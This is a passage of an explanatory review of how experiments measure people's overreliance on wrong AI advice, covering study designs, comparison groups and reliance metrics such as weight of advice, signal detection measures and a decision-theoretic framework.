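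Dratsch and colleagues call the first ten mammograms a training set, but ten correct suggestions in a row also give a radiologist reason to trust the system. The radiologists are then like people who meet the first mistake of a system that has served them well, which is a situation worth studying. However, the first ten cases also give a misleading picture of the AI. It was right on 70% of the next 40 mammograms, and a system with that accuracy would get its first ten cases all right less than 3% of the time. A radiologist who recognised that the first ten suggestions were good therefore had sound reasons to expect better advice than she later received.

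The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond when a seemingly excellent AI gets worse without warning. Its overreliance figures are probably higher than they would have been if the errors had been scattered from the start. The size of the difference is unknown because every radiologist began with the same ten correct suggestions. If radiologists trust an AI as readily as the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments did, those suggestions may have added little to their trust. But Gaube and colleagues' radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, so early correct suggestions may have more effect in this profession. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, also reported that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists who read without the AI, so some of the wrong ratings may be mistakes the radiologists would have made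 anyway.

Starting with errors has the opposite risk. Vicente and Matute cite earlier studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less. They wanted to study the effect of telling people about the AI's accuracy, which a bad first impression could have obscured. They therefore randomised the order of the samples but kept the wrong recommendations out of the first ten. With complete randomisation, some participants would have seen two or three errors in the first ten samples and others none, even though the order would have balanced out across the whole group.

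*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports an experiment in which errors clustered in the middle. Some of the 131 participants sorted geometric shapes into two categories according to a hidden rule, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone. In a later session they saw 216 images with simulated AI advice, which was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

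Peters and Scharlau scored performance with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, where zero means guessing. The average was about 2.0 before the bad phase, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 again afterwards. If participants had stopped using the advice, their final scores should have fallen towards the 0.95 they averaged when working alone. Peters and Scharlau infer that people used the advice about as much after the bad phase as before it.

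Participants also rated their trust in the AI's advice five times during the session, and these ratings followed a different pattern. The first drop in accuracy, to 75%, produced no clear change in the ratings. They fell only after accuracy had dropped to 60% and then 45%, and they did not recover when the advice improved. A researcher who asked about trust only at the end would have recorded the lasting effect of the bad phase, even though performance had returned to normal. The timing of ratings is therefore a design choice, like the timing of errors. If researchers ask only once, they can't tell whether participants are judging the AI's whole record or its worst stretch.

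### What participants hear about the AI's accuracy

Before the task began, Vicente and Matute told some of their 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which they rounded to make it easier to understand. Students who heard "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of the samples with wrong advice, compared with 20% for those who heard "80% correct" and 29% for those given no figure. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The only clear difference was between the students who heard "20% wrong" and those given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the wrong recommendations.

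It appeared there because the uninformed students followed more wrong advice on the second five errors than on the first five, whereas growing suspicion would have made them follow less. Yet they judged the AI's quality fairly accurately. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, they guessed 22.3% on average, which was closer to the truth than either of the other groups' guesses. The students who had been told "80% correct" guessed 35%.

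A vaguer warning also worked in a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online. Half read that AI systems can make biased or wrong recommendations, and they misclassified about 17% of the samples that came with wrong advice. The other half read only that such systems can reduce human error, and they misclassified about 30%. In a third experiment, the warning again gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more mistakes than a group that worked without it.

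Peters and Scharlau had less success. They told half their participants to remain cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants agreed with 44% of the wrong advice, and the others with 46%. The cautious group also benefited slightly less from correct advice.

One likely reason for the different results is that the tasks differed in difficulty. A participant who is warned about the tissue samples can look again and see which colour is more common. Someone judging whether a face is real may look again and still be unable to tell, so the warning makes her doubt good and bad advice alike. The comparison groups also differed. Peters and Scharlau told everyone that the AI might make some errors and tested whether a stronger message added anything, whereas Vicente and Matute compared a warning with no warning.

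Vicente and Matute's task could also hide the harm a warning does. Apart from the samples on which the AI was wrong, participants classified nearly everything correctly whether or not they had been warned. They hardly needed the AI for this, so a warning that made them ignore good advice would barely have lowered their accuracy. To find out whether a warning makes people more discerning or merely more sceptical, researchers need some cases in which correct advice prevents a mistake people would otherwise make.

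Any accuracy that researchers state should also be close to the AI's actual accuracy in the study. If they tell participants that an AI is right 95% of the time and then make 30% of its advice wrong, participants who follow the wrong advice may do so because they believed the researchers. That would be a good way to study what happens when a company exaggerates how well its product works, but a poor way to study whether people trust AI too much of their own accord.

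## What should wrong AI advice be compared with?

Suppose 40 out of 100 doctors diagnose a patient correctly after reading wrong advice from an AI. The score may be low because the case was hard, or a colleague's wrong advice might have misled just as many doctors. To find out, researchers have to compare these doctors with others who saw the same case under different conditions. The table gives invented results for doctors assigned at random to four groups of 100.

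| What the doctors see | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Right advice, labelled as an AI's | 85 |
| No advice | 60 |
| Wrong advice, labelled as a colleague's | 45 |
| The same wrong advice, labelled as an AI's | 40 |

The doctors with wrong AI advice scored 45 points lower than those with right AI advice. This gap shows that the advice influenced them, but it overstates the harm, because 25 of those points come from the benefit of right advice. Compared with no advice, wrong AI advice lowered scores by 20 points. The same advice from a colleague lowered them by 15, so only five of the 20 points depend on the AI label.

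None of these gaps measures overtrust directly, because trusting an AI too much is different from trusting it more than a colleague. If doctors follow a colleague's bad advice as often as an AI's, they may overtrust both. Even with the 20 points of harm, it could be reasonable to use a source that is nearly always right.

### Wrong advice against no advice

Dratsch and colleagues could not say how much harm the AI's wrong suggestions did, because they had no readings without the AI. The researchers who studied brain aneurysms could, because their readers also worked without it. The inexperienced readers did better without the AI's false marks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, describes a similar result among 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than at baseline. Right advice made a correct decision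 ten times as likely, according to the review, though this probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

A comparison with no advice is harder to interpret when the AI is real and gives both right and wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions both unaided and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although they also adopted some of the model's mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

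Such averages help a hospital decide whether a tool is worth having, but they combine the gains from right advice with the losses from wrong advice. To measure the harm from errors, researchers need to compare the cases where the AI was wrong with the same cases decided without advice.

In a two-stage design, each participant's own first answer can serve as the no-advice comparison. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times.

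The 38 spoiled answers are good evidence that the AI misled people, but some experts might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. A group that reconsiders its answers without advice would show how often that happens.

### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

A trial in Pakistan shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias in 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

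The researchers left ChatGPT's six recommendations unchanged for 22 of the physicians and put errors into three of them for the other 22. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results.

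| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic accuracy (overall score)** | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| **Score for the top diagnosis alone** | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Simple subtraction gives smaller differences, of 11.6 and 14.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference in overall scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

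The two rows measure much the same thing because the overall score depends heavily on the top diagnosis. The score also covers the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps a physician proposes. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the registration from when the trial was still recruiting, gives up to 18 points for the top diagnosis and only one for each correct finding, so a physician who reasons well but settles on the wrong diagnosis gets a low score. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis just two points.

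The averages also don't show how strongly the errors affected physicians, because they combine three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. If the errors had no effect on how physicians handled the cases with right advice, the gap between the groups on the other three cases must have been twice the overall gap, or about 23 points by simple subtraction and 28 after adjustment. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of the overall scores was 30.5 points in the group with errors and 19.7 in the other group, as one would expect if physicians did well on some cases and badly on others.

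That supposition may be wrong, because a physician who catches one error may start to doubt the AI's good advice too. Part of the loss would then come from cases in which the AI was right. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities with scores for each case. Both groups diagnosed the same six patients, so researchers can compare physicians who saw wrong advice on a patient with those who saw unaltered advice on the same patient.

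Many physicians may never have seen some of the errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who didn't open a wrong recommendation can't have followed it, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger than the average effect. Comparing physicians who consulted ChatGPT with those who didn't wouldn't measure that effect reliably, because people may ask for help when they are already unsure, and they would then make more mistakes whatever the AI told them.

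The trial can't show whether using AI made the physicians worse, because both groups had ChatGPT. If physicians working alone would have scored 65%, even those who saw the errors were better off with ChatGPT, but if they would have scored 80%, three errors in six cases were enough to make it harmful overall. Some readers have nonetheless taken the trial as evidence of harm. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, described the 14 points as a reduction "from AI exposure".

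### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raised a different objection to the trial, arguing that the effect resembles that of any inaccurate information, including a colleague's. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may also stop looking for a better one, but that would not be automation bias.

No physician in the trial received the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name, so the results can't show whether physicians would have been more careful with human advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, and so to a failure to check. But a physician who checked the recommendation against the case and found it convincing would score just as low. To tell physicians who checked from those who didn't, researchers would need to record what each one looked up before answering, or how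 long she spent on the case.

Physicians with training in AI did considerably worse when the AI's advice was wrong, and their patients would be no better off even if a colleague could have caused the same mistake. An AI's mistakes may also spread further, since one system can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals.

For a hospital, it may be more useful to compare wrong AI advice with no advice than with a colleague's. Rodman and Zwaan make a similar point about evaluating medical AI in general. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of one of their articles, researchers should ask whether a clinician working with an AI does better than human reasoning alone.

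Qazi and colleagues could have made that comparison without recruiting anyone else. Each physician could have diagnosed two patients without advice, two with right advice and two with wrong advice, with each patient appearing under all three conditions across the group. The 44 physicians would have produced 88 answers under each condition. Adding advice from a colleague would require more physicians, especially if researchers showed each person only one label, as Gaube and colleagues did.

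### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark supposedly given to a student's exercise. The mark was always five out of ten and always wrong. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had given it, which allows a comparison that the Pakistani trial lacks.

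The researchers also varied the direction of the error. The student deserved an eight in the harsh version, with four of five answers right, and a two in the lenient version, with one right. The teachers received a list showing which answers were correct, so they did not have to find the mistakes themselves. Each teacher saw one version and gave one mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the mark the student deserved. A larger distance means the teacher corrected less of the error.

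| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh (fair mark 8)** | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 larger with AI |
| **Too lenient (fair mark 2)** | 1.930 | 1.813 | 0.108 smaller with AI |

Teachers therefore corrected the harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the distance by 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384. The plain averages differ by 0.200, or 14%. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, and the effect is statistically significant with or without the personal characteristics. Both differences are less than one mark out of ten.

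In the lenient version, the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 0.63 marks smaller with the AI label to 0.41 larger, so these data alone don't rule out an effect as big as the one in the harsh version. But Goulas and colleagues also analysed both versions together and found that the label had a significantly larger effect when the mark was too harsh.

The label may be a smaller problem than how little teachers in every group corrected the suggested mark. In the harsh version, that mark was three points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had suggested it still gave marks about 1.4 points from the fair one. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, concluded from this that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, whoever had supposedly set it. Goulas and colleagues also describe strong anchoring.

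But no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining distance from the fair mark the suggestion caused. Teachers may have other reasons for departing from the fair mark. Some told the researchers that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account. A teacher who dislikes giving anyone a two might have given a four even if nobody had suggested a five. Comparing the two versions is also risky, because generosity moves a mark towards an eight but away from a two.

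The teachers' opinions of the AI did not match their behaviour. They rated its ability lower than the colleague's in both versions, although the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Megalokonomou told the psychology news site PsyPost, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This explanation is weaker than the main result because teachers rated ability after choosing a mark, and someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to speak well of whoever set it. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to it because they thought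 it more able.

Because teachers had the list of correct answers in front of them, the experiment tests whether they will overrule an obvious mistake, not whether they would find one in a pile of essays late in the evening. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that real ambiguity and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI or more on their own judgement.

### Why the AI label has different effects

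The effect of the AI label has varied in other experiments. Gaube and colleagues found no clear difference in physicians' diagnoses, while the online participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment followed an AI with a perfect record far more often than a person with the same record. By contrast, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) found in *AI adoption by human experts* that doctors gave AI less weight than a familiar test. They asked 372 primary care physicians in Denmark to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some physicians read that the result was an AI prediction, and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test.

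The stated accuracy was the same under both labels, but the physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. About a third of them largely ignored the AI. The physicians seem to have trusted the AI too little compared with the equally accurate dipstick, although they may also have trusted the dipstick too much.

These experiments compare AI with alternatives as different as an experienced radiologist, an anonymous survey participant and a strip of chemically treated paper. People have different reasons to follow each of these, so a result such as "people prefer AI advice" may depend as much on the alternative as on the AI.

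People may also assume one source is more accurate when researchers don't tell them otherwise. If a teacher believes that marking software makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues, it may be sensible for her to give its mark more weight, even if that mark is wrong. Huang and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by holding the accuracy constant. Goulas and colleagues gave no accuracy figures, so their result shows that the AI label made teachers correct harsh marks less, but not that teachers trusted the AI more than it deserved.

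### When both groups see the errors

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to reduce the damage from wrong advice, which they had measured earlier. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for every physician.

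One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues about accuracy whenever they opened a recommendation: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and a rating of that particular recommendation with a coloured light beside it. The rating was based on the average from three language models of different families. According to Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

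The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, but the benefit could be slight or substantial. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one made the difference.

Comparing physicians with and without cues, when both groups receive planted errors, can't show how much overtrust there was to begin with. Suppose the group without cues scored 70% and the group with cues 77.6%. If physicians would have scored 78% with error-free recommendations, the errors lowered scores by eight points and the cues recovered nearly all of the loss. If physicians would have scored 90%, the errors lowered scores by 20 points and the cues recovered only 38% of the loss. Both cases are consistent with the same two scores, so researchers would need a third group, with no planted errors, to distinguish them.

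Without the cues, the physicians in the second trial might have lost more or less than the 14 points lost in the first. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the researchers did not randomly assign physicians to one trial or the other. Comparing the trials therefore doesn't establish that the cues prevented just over half of the loss.

Some of the 7.6 points may also have come from physicians accepting correct advice. Three of the six recommendations were right, and a green light could have persuaded a doubtful physician to accept one of them. That would reduce underreliance, which is useful but isn't evidence that overtrust fell. Separate scores for cases with right and wrong advice would show how much of the improvement came from each.

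The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in a hospital. Other language models had a good chance of disagreeing with errors that the researchers had inserted. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make it too, and the physician could see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

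## How is overreliance calculated from people's answers?

Researchers measure overreliance in several ways, which can give very different results for the same answers. Suppose two nurses, Dora and Emil, decide whether each of ten patients needs to see a doctor that day. Each nurse answers alone, sees an AI's recommendation and answers again. The AI is right about six patients and wrong about four. Dora and Emil give the same first answer for every patient, so only their reactions to the advice differ. The answers they changed are in bold.

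| Patient | AI's advice | First answer (both nurses) | Dora's final answer | Emil's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | **Right** | **Right** |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | **Right** | Wrong |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Right | **Wrong** |
| 8, 9 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

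Dora corrected two mistakes and finished with eight right answers. Emil corrected one mistake but gave up one right answer, so he finished with six, as many as he started with.

| Measure | Formula | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement rate** | final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | 6/10 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |
| **Share of wrong advice followed** | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong recommendations | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
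| **Switch fraction** | switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the advice | 2/6 = 33% | 2/6 = 33% |
| **Relative AI reliance** | mistakes corrected ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | right answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

### Agreement, wrong advice followed and switches

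The agreement rate requires only the advice and the final answers, so a hospital could calculate it from its records without knowing which recommendations were right. But the rate is the same for Dora and Emil, even though the AI helped only one of them. It also tends to be high when both the person and the AI are good at the task, because they often reach the same answer independently.

To calculate the share of wrong advice followed, researchers need to know the right answers, but they can use a one-stage design. This measure does distinguish Emil from Dora, though it also counts patient 10 against Dora, who had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. She therefore appears to overrely a quarter of the time, even though the AI never misled her.

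Researchers also use "overreliance" for other fractions. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of cases where the first answer differed from the advice. By that formula, Emil's overreliance is one in six, or 17%. Dividing instead by the three cases where he started out right and the AI was wrong gives 33%. The share of wrong advice he followed is 50%. Readers therefore can't compare overreliance figures from two papers without checking both formulas.

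Calculating the switch fraction requires people's first answers but no answer key. A switch from wrong to right raises it as much as a switch from right to wrong, so Dora and Emil score the same. It measures overreliance only if every switch is a mistake, as in Jones and colleagues' third experiment.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then often calculate the weight of advice:

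weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

The formula requires people to give a first answer before they see the advice. Goulas and colleagues couldn't have used it, because their teachers saw the suggested mark before giving their own. The formula also works poorly when the first answer is close to the advice. If the pathologist starts at 39%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 42%, the weight is 3, although she moved only three points. If she starts at exactly 40%, the formula divides by zero.

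An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants adopted the advice and half ignored it. The weight also doesn't measure whether moving improved the answer. The pathologist's move from 20% to 30% made her answer worse if the true figure is 20%, but better if it is 40%. Researchers studying overreliance therefore need to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice.

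### Corrected mistakes and kept answers

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the last two measures in the table as a pair. When the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct. When the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep.

Both measures leave out cases where the first answer already matched the advice. Dora got patient 10 wrong both times, and her answers don't show whether she was relying on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise warns that researchers can't infer reliance from such cases. But leaving them out means that neither measure detects harm from false reassurance. Dora might have reconsidered patient 10 if the AI had disagreed or if she had seen no advice.

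Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI misjudged half of the reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, and the other also saw which words had influenced them.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative AI reliance** | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 71.9% | 69.5% |

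The rise in relative AI reliance is borderline statistically significant, and the fall in relative self-reliance could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighted words reduced underreliance, and they take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

That second conclusion is doubtful. Without highlighted words, participants kept 71.9% of their right answers, which means they switched to the AI's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They switched 29.6% of the time when it was right. They hardly distinguished between good and bad advice, and they kept most of their right answers because they seldom changed any answer. With highlighted words, the gap between the two rates grew to about eight percentage points, so the highlighting may have helped people tell good advice from bad.

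In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only the features that influenced the AI, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The examples may simply have made people readier to accept the AI's answer, which would have looked like a success if only relative AI reliance had been reported.

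Each measure also uses only some of a person's answers. Schemmer and colleagues' participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so each had roughly four chances to correct a mistake and four to keep a right answer. One different answer could change a person's score by about 25 points. The cases that count may also differ between people. A skilled participant makes few mistakes, probably on the hardest cases, so her relative AI reliance is calculated from a few hard cases, while a beginner's also includes easy ones.

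*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a single figure, the share of correct final answers among cases where the first answer differed from the advice. Dora scores 83% and Emil 50%. However, a nurse who always switched to the advice, or never did, would also score 50% on these patients.

### What the field counts

Raees and Papangelis found that the 22 experiments they reviewed took three different views of appropriate reliance. Ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, including Dora's answer for patient 10. Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, which leaves that answer out. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Under this view, Dora's answer is detrimental reliance. Two experiments can therefore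 report different amounts of overreliance simply because they classify the same answers differently.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, and in nearly half of them the task had little to do with the participants' expertise. Three used medical tasks, such as diagnosis or prescribing, but two of these recruited crowd workers online. So these measures are well established for online participants doing unfamiliar tasks, but researchers have used them much less with professionals.

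All of these formulas also assume that advice is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's answer may be partly right, or may concern a question with no agreed answer. Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how closely people's essays resembled the AI's suggestion in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. This resemblance can show that the AI influenced the essays, but not whether the influence was harmful.

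### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, can show whether a warning has made people more discerning or merely more suspicious. Peters and Scharlau used it to score how well people sorted images. To study reliance, researchers can apply it to the advice itself, with two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

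H is the share of right advice that people accept, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The value of d′ measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and is zero if they can't. The value of c is negative if they generally lean towards accepting advice and positive if they lean towards rejecting it.

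In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted 83.5% of correct recommendations and 50% of incorrect ones. Since z(83.5%) is about 0.97 and z(50%) is 0, d′ is about 0.97 and c is about −0.49. The participants could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but they leaned towards accepting both. The table compares them with two invented groups that accept incorrect recommendations less often.

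| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original group** | 83.5% | 50.0% | 0.97 | −0.49 |
| **More suspicious group** | 68.7% | 31.3% | 0.97 | 0 |
| **More discerning group** | 83.5% | 31.3% | 1.46 | −0.24 |

Both invented groups follow 31.3% of the wrong advice, so they have improved equally on overreliance alone. But the suspicious group also rejects much more good advice and is no better at telling good advice from wrong advice.

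*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a change that seems to be mostly in c. Some participants could see that the AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and written details agreed, and they followed its overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement didn't make the advice more reliable, because the researchers had made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

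In a one-stage design, d′ can be misleading because it also depends on how well people do the task themselves. Imagine a doctor who makes yes-or-no diagnoses, is right 70% of the time and never looks at the AI's advice. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, her answers will match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Her d′ is then about 1.05, higher than the original group's, although she hasn't judged any of the advice. A two-stage design reduces this problem because researchers can analyze only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

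The formulas also fail when someone accepts all or none of the advice, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually adjust such scores slightly or pool the answers of many people. The standard version assumes that how convincing advice seems follows one bell curve for right advice and another of equal width for wrong advice. A handful of planted errors is too few to confirm this.

Even a perfect measurement of c would not show how readily people should accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that the best value depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. A neutral attitude works best when the two are equally accurate. It is best to accept more advice when the AI is much better than the person, and less when it is worse.

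### When following every recommendation is best

Suppose an AI is right in 90 out of 100 cases, while a person working alone is right in 70. If she can't tell which recommendations are wrong, her best strategy is to follow them all. She will get 90 cases right, but her measured overreliance will be 100% because she followed all ten wrong recommendations. If she ignores the AI in a yes-or-no task, she will agree with only about three of the ten wrong recommendations. Her measured overreliance will fall to about 30%, but she will make 30 mistakes instead of ten.

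If the AI is right in only 50 cases, following every recommendation gives her 50 right answers instead of the 70 she could get alone, so the same behaviour is now a bad strategy. To judge this behaviour, researchers need to know how accurate the AI is, how accurate the person is, and whether she has any way to spot the AI's errors.

Planted errors can make always following the AI a bad strategy when it would normally be a sensible one. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right about 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Someone who always followed it would have scored 50%, slightly worse than the average person working alone. On an ordinary set of reviews, the same person would probably have done far better by following the AI than by trusting her own judgment.

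How much harm each mistake does also matters. If the AI's ten mistakes are missed cancers and the person's 30 are unnecessary scans, the strategy that gets the most answers right may do the most harm.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a method by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the participant's own answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how often each answer tends to be right in similar cases and chooses the one with the better expected result.

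Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she sides with the AI. In a two-stage experiment with yes-or-no answers, this share is the switch fraction. She overrelies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrelies if it is lower, so a single wrong answer no longer counts as overreliance by itself.

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 63 cases and both wrong in three. They will disagree in the other 34, with the AI right in 27 and the person in seven. If ten of these disagreements involve blurred images and the AI is right in only three of those, then it is right in all 24 disagreements over sharp images.

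The ideal decision-maker uses the AI's answer on the sharp images and the person's own answer on the blurred ones. This gives 94 right answers, four more than always following the AI. The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI in 24 of the 34 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 71%. The table compares the ideal decision-maker with Fay, who follows every recommendation, and Gus, who follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker but often on the wrong images.

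| | Sides with the AI (34 disagreements) | Wrong advice followed (10 cases) | Right answers (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal decision-maker** | 24 | 3 | 94 |
| **Fay** | 34 | 10 | 90 |
| **Gus** | 24 | 8 | 84 |

Fay loses four right answers because she relies on the AI too often. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Gus relies on it exactly as often as he should, but he loses ten right answers because he chooses the wrong occasions. They call this discrimination loss. Gus looks slightly better than Fay on the share of wrong advice followed, although he makes six more mistakes. The two also need different help. Fay needs to know that the AI is poor at blurred images, while telling Gus to trust it more or less in general would not help.

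Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations didn't help because they made people overrely on it. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

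In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, always following the AI beat what participants achieved in every condition. The AI was so much better than the participants that they could hardly have improved on it, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. In the third, an earlier experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them recognise when the AI was wrong.

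The method requires each person's own answer and assumes that the final answer is either that one or the AI's, so it doesn't suit estimates that people can adjust by degrees. The ideal decision-maker is also hard to simulate when every case is different. If only one review in the data has a certain wording, a computer that learns from the data will always identify correctly whether that review is fake, which no real person could do. Guo and colleagues' main analysis uses this unrealistically high standard, so some of the errors it counts against people may be ones that nobody could have caught. They report that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

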